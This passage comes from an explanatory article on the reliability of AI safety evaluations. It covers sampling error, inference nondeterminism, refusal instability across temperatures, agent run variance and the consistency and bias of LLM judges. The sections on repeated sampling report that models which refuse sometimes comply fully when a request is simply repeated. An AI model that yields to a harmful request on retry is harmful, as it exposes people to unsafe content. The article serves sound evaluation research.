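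Ball and colleagues showed the same problem in GPT-4. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, using 500 random lists for each version of the task. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. With the words "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of "mango" and "peach", accuracy was 29.6%. The usual margin of error for the first figure is only about 4.4 points, because it accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of wording or nouns. Newer models presumably count much better, but their margins of error would also leave out anything the testers didn't vary.

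Clark's critics replied that experimenters can often control the items instead of treating them as random. Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in 1999 that researchers don't usually pick words at random (summarised in Schuurman, 2011). They said an analysis that treats only people as random is enough if researchers carefully match the words in each condition, or rotate them so that every word appears in every condition.

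This reply helps less with AI benchmarks. Giving two chatbots the same prompts matches their tests perfectly, so neither gets an easier one. But the prompts may still happen to hit more of one chatbot's weak spots than the other's. In the paired example, B failed 15 items that A passed, and a different thousand items might have included fewer like these. Anyone who wants to say that A is safer in general still has to count this variation as error.

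### Are benchmark items a sample of anything?

The strict calculation for generalized accuracy treats the items as random draws from a population. An obvious objection is that developers don't draw items at random. They write prompts, edit them and throw some away, and there is no list of all harmful requests to draw from. On this view, the standard error of 0.44 points describes variation from random sampling that never took place.

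Statisticians have long worked with populations that nobody can list. William Gosset ("Student") wrote in 1908 that the large population behind a sample "need not actually exist", according to *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025). For a benchmark, the population could be all the prompts that the same authors might have written from the same instructions. The 0.44 points would then measure how much the score depends on which of those prompts they happened to write.

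That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the result narrower than it sounds. Real users may ask for different things, in different languages or over many messages, and no standard error accounts for that difference. NIST recommends that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Disclosure allows others to challenge those assumptions. A developer could also test the assumption here by having the same authors write a second set of prompts. If the scores on the two sets differed by much more than the standard errors predict, the assumption would be wrong.

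The assumption that items are independent often fails measurably, because many benchmarks contain several items from the same source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. With 100 questions from separate problems, the usual 95% interval contained the right value 99% of the time. With ten versions each of ten problems, it did so only 54% of the time, because the usual standard error was still about 3.4 points while the scores varied by 9.2.

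A simple correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (V − 1) × ρ)

where V is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Here the factor was 2.77, which gives 9.4 points, close to the measured value. The 100 questions contained about as much information as 13 independent ones, which shows how little a developer may gain by padding a benchmark with reworded prompts.

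The alternative is to treat the items as fixed. This requires no assumption about where they came from, but the conclusion then applies only to those items. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) discusses the same choice in survey statistics. It describes both targets as sensible but notes that an interval for one may not be valid for the other.

### Which safety claims need which accuracy?

Ye recommends the fixed target for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider target when the problems stand in for a population of tasks. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where learners only need to know those questions, but argues that on most benchmarks people care about the underlying ability. Safety claims include both claims about the specific test items and claims about the underlying ability.

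| Claim | What it needs | What the margin has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's violation rate on this benchmark is 2% | Benchmark accuracy | Answers and grading |
| The update reduced failures on a list of known attacks | Benchmark accuracy, paired | Answers and grading for both versions |
| The chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2% of requests like these | Generalized accuracy | Answers, grading and the choice of items |
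| Chatbot A is safer than chatbot B on requests like these | Generalized accuracy, paired | Answers, grading and items that affect the two differently |
| One conversation in 10,000 will contain an unsafe answer | A sample of real conversations | Answers, grading and the choice of conversations |

Some claims, such as safety grades, are ambiguous. A grade can mean that a system passed a particular test, which concerns benchmark accuracy. But a customer who uses the grade to predict how the chatbot will behave needs generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error.

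It is hard to establish that a system "never" gives unsafe answers, even to a fixed set of prompts. Ye shows that repeated runs give only a lower limit on the share of items that can produce a given result. If a chatbot fails at least once on 20 of 500 prompts, those 20 can produce an unsafe answer, but the other 480 may also have a small chance of doing so unless the system is deterministic.

The distinction also applies to claims that a system's remaining failures are only noise. Suppose a review finds that the grader was wrong about all 20 of the deterministic system's failures and right about all 980 of its passes. The system then has a perfect record on these 1,000 items, but it may still fail on others.

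## How much do safety results change when the same system is tested again?

When testers rerun a safety benchmark on the same chatbot, the verdicts on individual prompts often change, but the total score on a test of several hundred prompts usually moves by only about a point. Results can vary more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

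A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model's answer to a harmful request has a 95% chance of beginning with "Sorry" and a 5% chance of beginning with "Sure". About one answer in 20 will then begin with "Sure", and that answer will probably go on to comply with the request.

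The temperature setting changes these probabilities before the draw. The program raises each one to the power of 1/temperature and rescales them to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1 they stay the same, while at 0.5 the chance of "Sure" falls from 5% to about 0.3%. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so this model should say "Sorry" every time.

In practice, answers vary even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, begins its explanation with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

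A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Many programs split up their sums differently for small and large batches. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times of day, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Thinking Machines points out that the same batch of requests normally gives exactly the same output every time, so the unpredictability comes from other users' activity on the server. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order.

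The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test.

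The number and type of graphics processors also affect the results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is largest in models that reason at length before answering, because a small rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning.

### How many verdicts change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often changing the temperature or random seed turns a refusal into partial or full compliance. The experiment used 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

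Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings. This count includes prompts where only one of the 20 answers was labeled differently from the rest. The most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 answers for only 7% to 12% of prompts.

Most benchmarks use a single temperature, so the results for each temperature are more relevant to a rerun. The last column below shows how often one answer from Llama 3.1 8B got the same label as the majority of its five answers to the same prompt.

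| Temperature | Prompts with more than one label in five runs (range over four models) | Single answers that match the majority (Llama 3.1 8B only) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% to 12% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 10% to 18% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 11% to 20% | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 13% to 24% | 90.3% |

The agreement figures are slightly too high, because each answer is one of the five that determine the majority. They also come from a different judge model than the figures in the middle column.

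Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label. When Larsen merged the labels into safe and unsafe, the average fell to 17.8% if partial answers counted as unsafe and 11.4% if they counted as safe.

Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. Grading noise alone therefore explains nine of the 81 prompts whose labels changed for this model at that temperature. It may explain many more, since this check covers only prompts with identical answers. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would change the label on about 51. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on only one of the 643 prompts with identical answers.

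The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable by the 16-out-of-20 standard, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model that has learned clear rules about self-harm may not have learned any about quoting a song.

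### Why the total barely moves

Suppose 100 of the 876 prompts each have an independent 50% chance of getting an unsafe answer, and the other 776 always give the same result. The number of unsafe answers then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5, so the unsafe rate across all 876 prompts has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 percentage points.

If the testers run the benchmark twice, the verdict will change on about 50 of the coin-toss prompts. Some will go from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe, so most of the changes cancel out. Each change raises or lowers the difference between the two runs' totals by one. If D prompts change independently, the standard deviation of that difference is √D, which for 50 changes is about 7 answers, or 0.8 points.

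The chatbot in our first example had 10 unsafe answers one day and 13 the next. A difference of three is typical when the verdict changes on about nine of the 500 prompts.

Similar reasoning applies to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, where nearly a quarter of the 876 prompts changed label at least once and 9.7% of answers differed from the majority for their prompt. Even allowing for there being only five answers per prompt, the standard deviation of the model's overall refusal rate is at most a little over one percentage point.

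The changes cancel out only if they are independent, so a server fault or a model update between runs can still move the total. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* warns that such shared conditions would make the usual margins of error too narrow. Changing the temperature can also shift the total. In Larsen's experiment, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, perhaps because the models wrote less coherent text at that setting. Testers comparing two runs should therefore use the same temperature for both.

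### Tests of the model and tests of the chatbot

Testers usually send prompts through an API, a programming interface that gives developers fairly direct access to a model. Most people use a website or app, where the company adds hidden instructions and other software. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their nine benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. They ran every item five times through each type of interface, in fresh sessions with memory and personalisation switched off.

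Retest agreement, the share of items that two runs both got right or both got wrong, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 98.4% through the API and 97.8% through the chatbot, while GPT 5.4 Thinking had 96.5% agreement through the API and 90.9% through the chatbot. At the average rates, two runs on 200 items, the sample size used for BBQ, would typically differ in score by 1.2 points through the API and 1.6 through the chatbot.

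Hidden instructions may explain much of the chatbots' lower consistency. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of these instructions to their API requests, agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chatbots' figure.

The chatbots also scored 3.4 points lower on average than the models tested through the API, a difference that the instructions did not explain and that repeat testing through the API could not have revealed. On a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse through its website. This difference is systematic, although part of it may be because the website ran a slightly different version of the model, which outsiders can't check.

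### Agents vary more

An agent might search the web, read files and run programs before it finishes a task, and two runs can diverge at each step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 attempts at the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, by three models in two agent programs. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the testers picked. The standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

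A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks is 7.5 tasks for one run and 10.6 tasks for the difference between two runs. If the tasks vary independently, the √D rule implies that about 112 of them, more than a fifth, switch between success and failure from one run to the next. An improvement of two or three points measured from a single run may therefore be due entirely to chance.

Researchers often summarise this kind of variation with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) calculate it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions. The ICC is 1 if an agent always fails the same questions and 0 if every question has the same chance of failure. The researchers ran most of their agents 64 times on each question and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. Stable estimates took 8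 to 16 runs on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones. The variance between runs included more than the model's own randomness, because attempts that took over two minutes counted as wrong and a language model graded the answers.

Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises, but their own results give good reason to doubt this. On the 26 hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. These figures imply that the standard deviation of a single run's score rose from about 4 points to about 6 even though the ICC doubled, because an agent that succeeds nearly half the time has more room to vary than one that almost always fails. The 37.6-point gain is far too large to be chance, and that would still be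 true if the ICC had fallen.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ICC differently, as the share of variance that comes from differences between agent configurations. This is closer to the reliability coefficient of classical test theory. The paper warns that this figure can mislead on its own, because an agent can complete a run without making a genuine attempt, for example by running the wrong specialist model. It therefore also measures how consistently each configuration beats a trivial score, and how much scores vary among the runs that beat it. On a safety test, a run without a genuine attempt could look like good behaviour because the agent never got far enough to do harm.

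### When the individual prompts matter

Two systems with the same score can need quite different remedies. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models with five runs per task, and the university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses the results to distinguish consistent failures from inconsistent ones. If an agent always fails the same tasks, developers can identify those tasks and work on them, but they can't do this if it fails different tasks on every run.

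The distinction also matters when a user can ask again. The three chatbots all have a 2% violation rate, but the first always fails on the same 10 of 500 prompts, the second fails half the time on 20, and the third fails 2% of the time on all 500. If someone tries every prompt ten times and needs only one unsafe answer to each, the first chatbot still gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts, while the second gives at least one to nearly 4% and the third to about 18%. After 50 tries per prompt, the third has given at least one unsafe answer to about 64%.

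Larsen estimated how many times a user would need to make the same request before a model complied fully. In 454 combinations of a prompt and a model, about 13% of the total, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. For half of these, a user would need two attempts or fewer on average. The 454 combinations include prompts that the models nearly always answered, so this result doesn't measure how easily a user can overcome a firm refusal by repeating the request.

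*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow testing with repeated sampling. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Four models, including GPT-4o, first answered each prompt three times at temperature zero. They then answered the same prompts 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. In the shallow test, 82% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures. Under repeated sampling, models failed intermittently on some prompts that had looked safe, and the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two.

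Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates the risk. It does miss many failures on individual prompts, but it doesn't bias the average failure rate over all prompts. A prompt that produces a failure 5% of the time will pass three tests in a row 86% of the time, but 100 in a row less than 1% of the time. If many prompts each fail 5% of the time, a single run will find failures on about 5% of them, which is the correct rate. More runs make that average more precise, but they don't raise it.

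Part of the twofold difference may also come from a change in scoring. The benchmark-style scores gave half credit to some answers, while the deep test counted every unsafe or incoherent answer as a failure. The shallow test still separated one model from the rest, with three models failing on roughly 7% to 11% of answers and the fourth on 32%.

For someone who relies on a system every day, the most useful figure may be how often it gets everything right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this idea, though it tests simple abilities rather than safety. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form families of four closely related questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be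 right across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

A fall of that size doesn't mean the models were unusually erratic. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, four answers will all be right only 89% of the time. Likewise, a chatbot that refuses 97% of harmful requests could still fail at least once in more than a tenth of sets of four.

The prompts were also harder for AI than ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

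## How consistent are the graders?

When a language model grades the same answer twice, it usually gives the same verdict if the case is clear and the verdict is a simple choice. Verdicts change more often when the case is close or the grader has to produce a detailed score or a full ranking. Replacing the grader with a different model can change many verdicts that the original grader gave consistently.

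Graders are easier to retest than chatbots because the answers stay fixed. Testers save the chatbot's answers, send them to the grader several times and compare the verdicts. They have to check that every verdict is new, because Anand found that reusing a grader's stored verdicts can make it look perfectly consistent. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) was an early application of psychometrics to repeated verdicts. It treated the repetitions like questionnaire items and measured their internal consistency with McDonald's omega, a coefficient similar to Cronbach's alpha.

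### Agreement beyond chance

Retest agreement is the simplest measure, but it can mislead on safety benchmarks because nearly all the answers are safe. For example, a grader might read the same 500 answers twice and flag 10 as unsafe each time.

| | Second run: unsafe | Second run: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First run: unsafe | 4 | 6 |
| First run: safe | 6 | 484 |

The two runs agree on 488 answers, or 97.6%, but the second run repeated only four of the ten unsafe verdicts from the first.

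Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each run flagged a random 2% of the answers, both would flag a given answer with probability 0.02² and both would pass it with probability 0.98², so they would agree 96.08% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.39, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A program that passed every answer would agree with the first run 98% of the time, more than the 97.6% agreement between the grader's two runs, but its kappa would be 0.

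Because both runs flagged the same number of answers, kappa here equals the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, coded as 1 and 0. Like other reliability coefficients, it depends on the group tested. If half of the 500 answers were unsafe and the grader still changed 12 verdicts, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.95. A low kappa on a benchmark with few failures doesn't prove that the grader changes many verdicts, so testers should publish the counts with it.

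Kappa can also measure how well a judge agrees with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers or declares a tie. The judges matched the human preference 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can explain only part of this gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about a third, which would give the best judge, at 84.9%, a kappa of 0.77 instead of the reported 0.51. The percentages also exclude ties, which are hard to match, while the kappas presumably include them.

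### A judge that failed its retest

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to test whether a language model can predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. They first had to show that the model's judgments were repeatable, and they preregistered the requirements for this before collecting the data. The judges failed to meet the requirements twice, and the project never got past this stage.

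In the first test, a judge read the beginnings of four solutions to an arithmetic problem and gave each a probability of being correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by these probabilities, repeated the requests during the same run and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The median correlation was 0.400, below the minimum of 0.90 they required.

In the second test, the judge ranked ten solutions in one answer. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang sent exact copies of 100 of these requests. The judge gave the same complete ranking in 78% of cases, below the 99% they required. There was no sign of a problem in the technical records. Every request had received a valid response, and the model name and other details returned with the responses had not changed.

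Zhu and Zhang identify three mechanisms:

- The judge was biased towards particular labels. An early version had to answer A or B, and swapping which letter meant "correct" shifted its judgments about as much as real differences between solutions did. Zhu and Zhang then asked every question both ways and averaged the results.
- Many solutions were practically tied. In a typical group, the two closest probabilities differed by less than a billionth, while the judge's probability for the same solution moved by about 0.007 between repetitions. The probabilities easily met the stability requirement that Zhu and Zhang had set for them, but the order of the solutions was largely random.
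- The servers returned different outputs for identical requests, as they do for chatbots when other users' requests share a batch.

A complete ranking of ten solutions orders 45 pairs, and it counts as changed even if only two neighbours swap places. In the 100 repeated requests, the judge chose the same top solution 95 times and put 98.6% of the pairs in the same order.

Follow-up tests showed that the day's delay did not cause the inconsistency. Rankings from the same day matched 80.5% of the time, and rankings from different days matched 80.0% of the time. A second round over five days gave nearly the same result, although rankings were noticeably less stable on one of the days. Zhu and Zhang also sent the requests to four providers and to a model on their own server, with software designed to keep batch size from affecting the results.

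| Where the judge ran | Complete rankings that matched |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 74% |
| Qwen | 78% |
| OpenAI | 85% |
| DeepSeek | 88% |
| Own server, no other traffic | 99% |
| Own server, eight other streams of requests | 89% |

The extra traffic raised disagreement on the researchers' own server from 1.3% to 10.8%. Both figures exclude malformed rankings, and including them would lower both. Other traffic can therefore cause as much instability as the commercial services showed, but the experiment doesn't prove that it caused the instability in those services. The experiment also covered only one model on one type of hardware.

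Averaging would have fixed only the second of the two tests. In a simulation, the first test failed in all 500 attempts, even with 748,000 requests, because averaging cannot put tied solutions in a meaningful order. For the ten-way rankings, a simulation suggested that two rankings, each combined from five, would match 98% of the time.

The audit is weak evidence about safety graders. The 0.400 comes from only 31 groups of solutions, although the two campaigns made almost 53,000 requests. The study's design produced the near-ties, since in about 84% of the problems the four solutions were either all right or all wrong. The judges also assessed arithmetic, not harmful answers. Zhu and Zhang expect less trouble where the cases are further apart. They advise measuring a judge's noise before setting a threshold for it, and they estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their requests would have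 shown that neither requirement was achievable.

### Judges that repeat themselves

Judges look very stable in other retests. Norman and colleagues had 17 of their 21 judges grade the same pairs of answers three to five times at temperature zero. They measured retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two sets of verdicts. On MT-Bench, alpha averaged 0.944, and eight judges exceeded 0.95. On JudgeBench, whose harder questions have objectively correct answers, it averaged 0.913, and only three judges exceeded 0.95.

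The figures are even more reassuring for *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark that tests whether models notice harmful intentions that emerge over several turns of a conversation about an image. GPT-5-mini scores the responses from 1 to 5. When Liu and colleagues repeated the scoring three times for five models, the standard deviation of a model's average score was never more than 0.07 points and usually below 0.02.

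That is good evidence that the benchmark's averages are stable, but weak evidence that single verdicts are. If every score had an independent random error of half a point, the average over 1,000 conversations would vary by only about 0.016 points.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ less than their headline figures suggest. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reran four judges ten times at temperature zero on large sets of chatbot comparisons. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports an average flip rate of 13.6% at temperature 1, but at temperature zero the rate fell to 2.8% for one of its two judges and 7.9% for the other.

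| Study | What the judge had to decide | Decisions that changed at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Better of two answers, or a tie | 3% (MT-Bench), 5% (JudgeBench) |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Better of two good answers, or a tie | 2.8% and 7.9% |
| Ayyagari | Better of two answers, or a tie | 0.1% to 10%, depending on the judge |
| Zhu and Zhang | Order of each pair in a ranking of ten | 1.4% |

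The studies don't all count changes the same way, so small differences between the rows mean little. The judge that failed its retest badly was still about as consistent as the others on each pair. It failed because passing required all 45 decisions to be consistent.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the majority over many repetitions. Two single runs disagree more often than that. If a quarter of the verdicts on a question differ from the majority, and only two verdicts are possible, two runs will disagree about it 37.5% of the time. Regrading a 100-question benchmark once could therefore change more than the 13 or 14 outcomes that the average flip rate suggests. However, *The Coin Flip Judge?* shuffled the order of the two answers between repetitions, so some flips may be due to position instead of chance.

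Most verdict changes occur on a minority of items. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found a flip rate of 2.9% on its 14 easy questions and 23.6% on its 15 hard ones. This contrast is partly circular, because "hard" meant having a high flip rate. Still, the hard questions were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning, and the easy ones about knowledge, role-play and extracting information.

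*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) provides better evidence that close verdicts flip more often, because it measured each judge's confidence before testing whether the verdict would flip. Each additional 0.1 in the judge's margin of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip. The prompts changed between the two verdicts, so the flips reflect sensitivity to irrelevant prompt changes as well as inconsistency on repetition.

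Consistency also depends on the form of the verdict. A judge that must name a winner turns a tiny preference into a definite choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, both answers typically scored above 9 out of 10 when the judges rated them separately, and the average gap of 0.2 to 0.4 points was smaller than the 1.2-point margin of error of a single rating. Numerical scores are also unstable, because there are more values to move between. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found that the scores five judges gave to business questions and answers varied substantially even at temperature zero, especially for completeness.

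A safety grader that chooses only between "safe" and "unsafe" should be fairly consistent on flat refusals and detailed bomb instructions, but less consistent on partial answers. If a benchmark contains mostly clear cases, its grader can be very consistent overall, while the few verdicts that change between runs are all on borderline answers, which determine the violation rate when it is low.

### Consistent and biased

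A judge that always preferred the first of two answers would have perfect retest reliability but would be useless. Norman and colleagues found a milder position bias in two of their models. Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992, but it favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Reversing the order changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 63% of the time.

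Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox and say that the most reproducible judges are among the least valid. Their data support a weaker claim, that high reliability doesn't rule out bias but doesn't cause it either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the third-highest reliability on MT-Bench and only a small position bias, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a reliability of 0.958 and almost no position bias.

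They recommend that anyone who reports a reliability above 0.95 also show that the position bias is below 0.10, meaning that neither position wins more than 60% of the time. They also recommend reporting kappa, repeating each verdict at least three times with stored responses switched off, and using at least two benchmarks.

Many safety graders see one answer at a time, so the order of answers can't bias them, but they can have other fixed biases. The label bias that Zhu and Zhang found would matter for any grader that answers "A" for safe and "B" for unsafe, and rerunning the grader with the same labels would never reveal it. Testers can look for such biases by changing details that should make no difference, such as the letters or the layout, and checking whether the verdicts change.

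### When the judge model changes

*The Coin Flip Judge?* compared the majority verdicts of two small OpenAI models, each taken over 50 repetitions. The two judges' majorities agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions (76%, kappa 0.51). This disagreement was largely systematic, because repetition had removed most of the random error. Rewording the instructions to the same judge also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

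Different judges can also produce different rankings. Ayyagari examined 15 comparisons between chatbots in which one was expected to win, for example because it was a newer version of the other. In 12 of them, the expected winner came out ahead in every rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Only eight of those 12 results held with every judge. Average scores on MT-Bench, which run from 1 to 10, differed by about two points depending on the judge.

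A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily a better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen 3 and four successive MiniMax models on four sets of human judgments. Moving from the smallest Qwen model to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, from 46% to 62%. No step from one MiniMax model to the next made a statistically significant difference. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen model scored slightly lower than the smallest. The more accurate judges had less position bias, but the latest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the order of the answers was reversed.

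Two graders with the same accuracy may make their mistakes on different answers. If a company changes its grader between two releases of a chatbot, a fall in the violation rate may have nothing to do with the chatbot. The company can check this by having the new grader score the old chatbot's saved answers.

Taking the majority of repeated verdicts makes a judge more consistent, but it can't remove errors the judge makes repeatedly on the same question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that three verdicts were enough to match the 50-verdict majority 90% of the time on average, and 11 were enough for 95%. On the hard questions, even 50 fell short of 95%. Yang and colleagues found that when one Qwen model voted several times on LLMBar, its errors were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 across votes, so extra votes barely changed its accuracy. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they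 would have been with independent errors.

### Checking a grader before use

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present a free tool from the research organisation RAND that tests a judge on the user's own benchmark. The user supplies sample answers, the grading instructions and the judge model. The tool then creates new test cases from the samples:

- exact copies, to see whether the judge repeats its verdict
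- versions with different spacing or indentation, different wording or a different length, which should get the same verdict
- versions that reverse the correct verdict, for example by making a safe answer unsafe
- answers written to deserve each score on a graded scale
- edited records of an agent's work, with violations added or removed

A language model writes the new cases, and a person can accept, correct or reject each one before the judge sees it. The tool then reports how often the judge gave the expected verdict. Dev and colleagues intend the tool to help users choose a grader and interpret a benchmark's results.

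None of the four judges tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, was reliable on every benchmark. With exact copies, the judges gave the expected verdict an average of 83% of the time on FORTRESS, a test of misuse that threatens public safety, and 68% on HarmBench, which covers harmful content more broadly. Both mainly require yes/no verdicts. On Persuade, where judges score school essays from 1 to 6, the average was 38%. This fits the pattern that scores on finer scales are harder to repeat, but a judge can also miss the expected score by giving the same wrong score every time.

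Exact copies averaged 68% on HarmBench, a useful baseline for the other tests. Changes in layout reduced the average by 6 to 18 points, to between 50% and 62%, which Dev and colleagues take as a sign that judges are sensitive to formatting. Longer versions scored 77%, higher than the exact copies, which suggests that much of the variation is noise or that some expected verdicts were wrong.

In the tests with agents, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 added violations, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each missed two. Gemini also wrongly flagged 4 of 16 records that the tool had edited to comply with the rules, and the others flagged one each. Missed violations would lower the measured violation rate, while wrong flags would raise it.

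With only 16 records, the difference between five misses and two could easily be chance. The other tests mostly used ten samples per benchmark, to save money and keep the human review manageable. Ten samples are enough to reveal a very erratic judge but too few to confirm that a judge is consistent, because one that repeats all ten verdicts could still change as many as a quarter of its verdicts on similar answers.

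## When failures are rare, how many of them are scoring errors?

When failures are rare, most reported failures can be scoring errors, because the grader can wrongly flag any of thousands of safe answers, while only a handful of answers are unsafe. The proportion of reported failures that are errors depends on how often the chatbot actually fails and on the grader's sensitivity (the fraction of unsafe answers it flags) and specificity (the fraction of safe answers it passes).

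### The noise floor

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 50 of them unsafe, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 scores them. The grader flags 45 of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 199 (2%) of the 9,950 safe ones. The testers therefore report a violation rate of 2.44% (244 of 10,000), almost five times the true rate of 0.5%. About four in five of the flagged answers are false alarms.

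The general formula is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For a chatbot that never fails, the first term is zero, so the observed rate is 1 − specificity. This noise floor is 2% here.

| True violation rate | Observed rate | False alarms among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
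| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 8% |

The floor also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer halves the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the observed rate falls by only 15%, from 2.88% to 2.44%.

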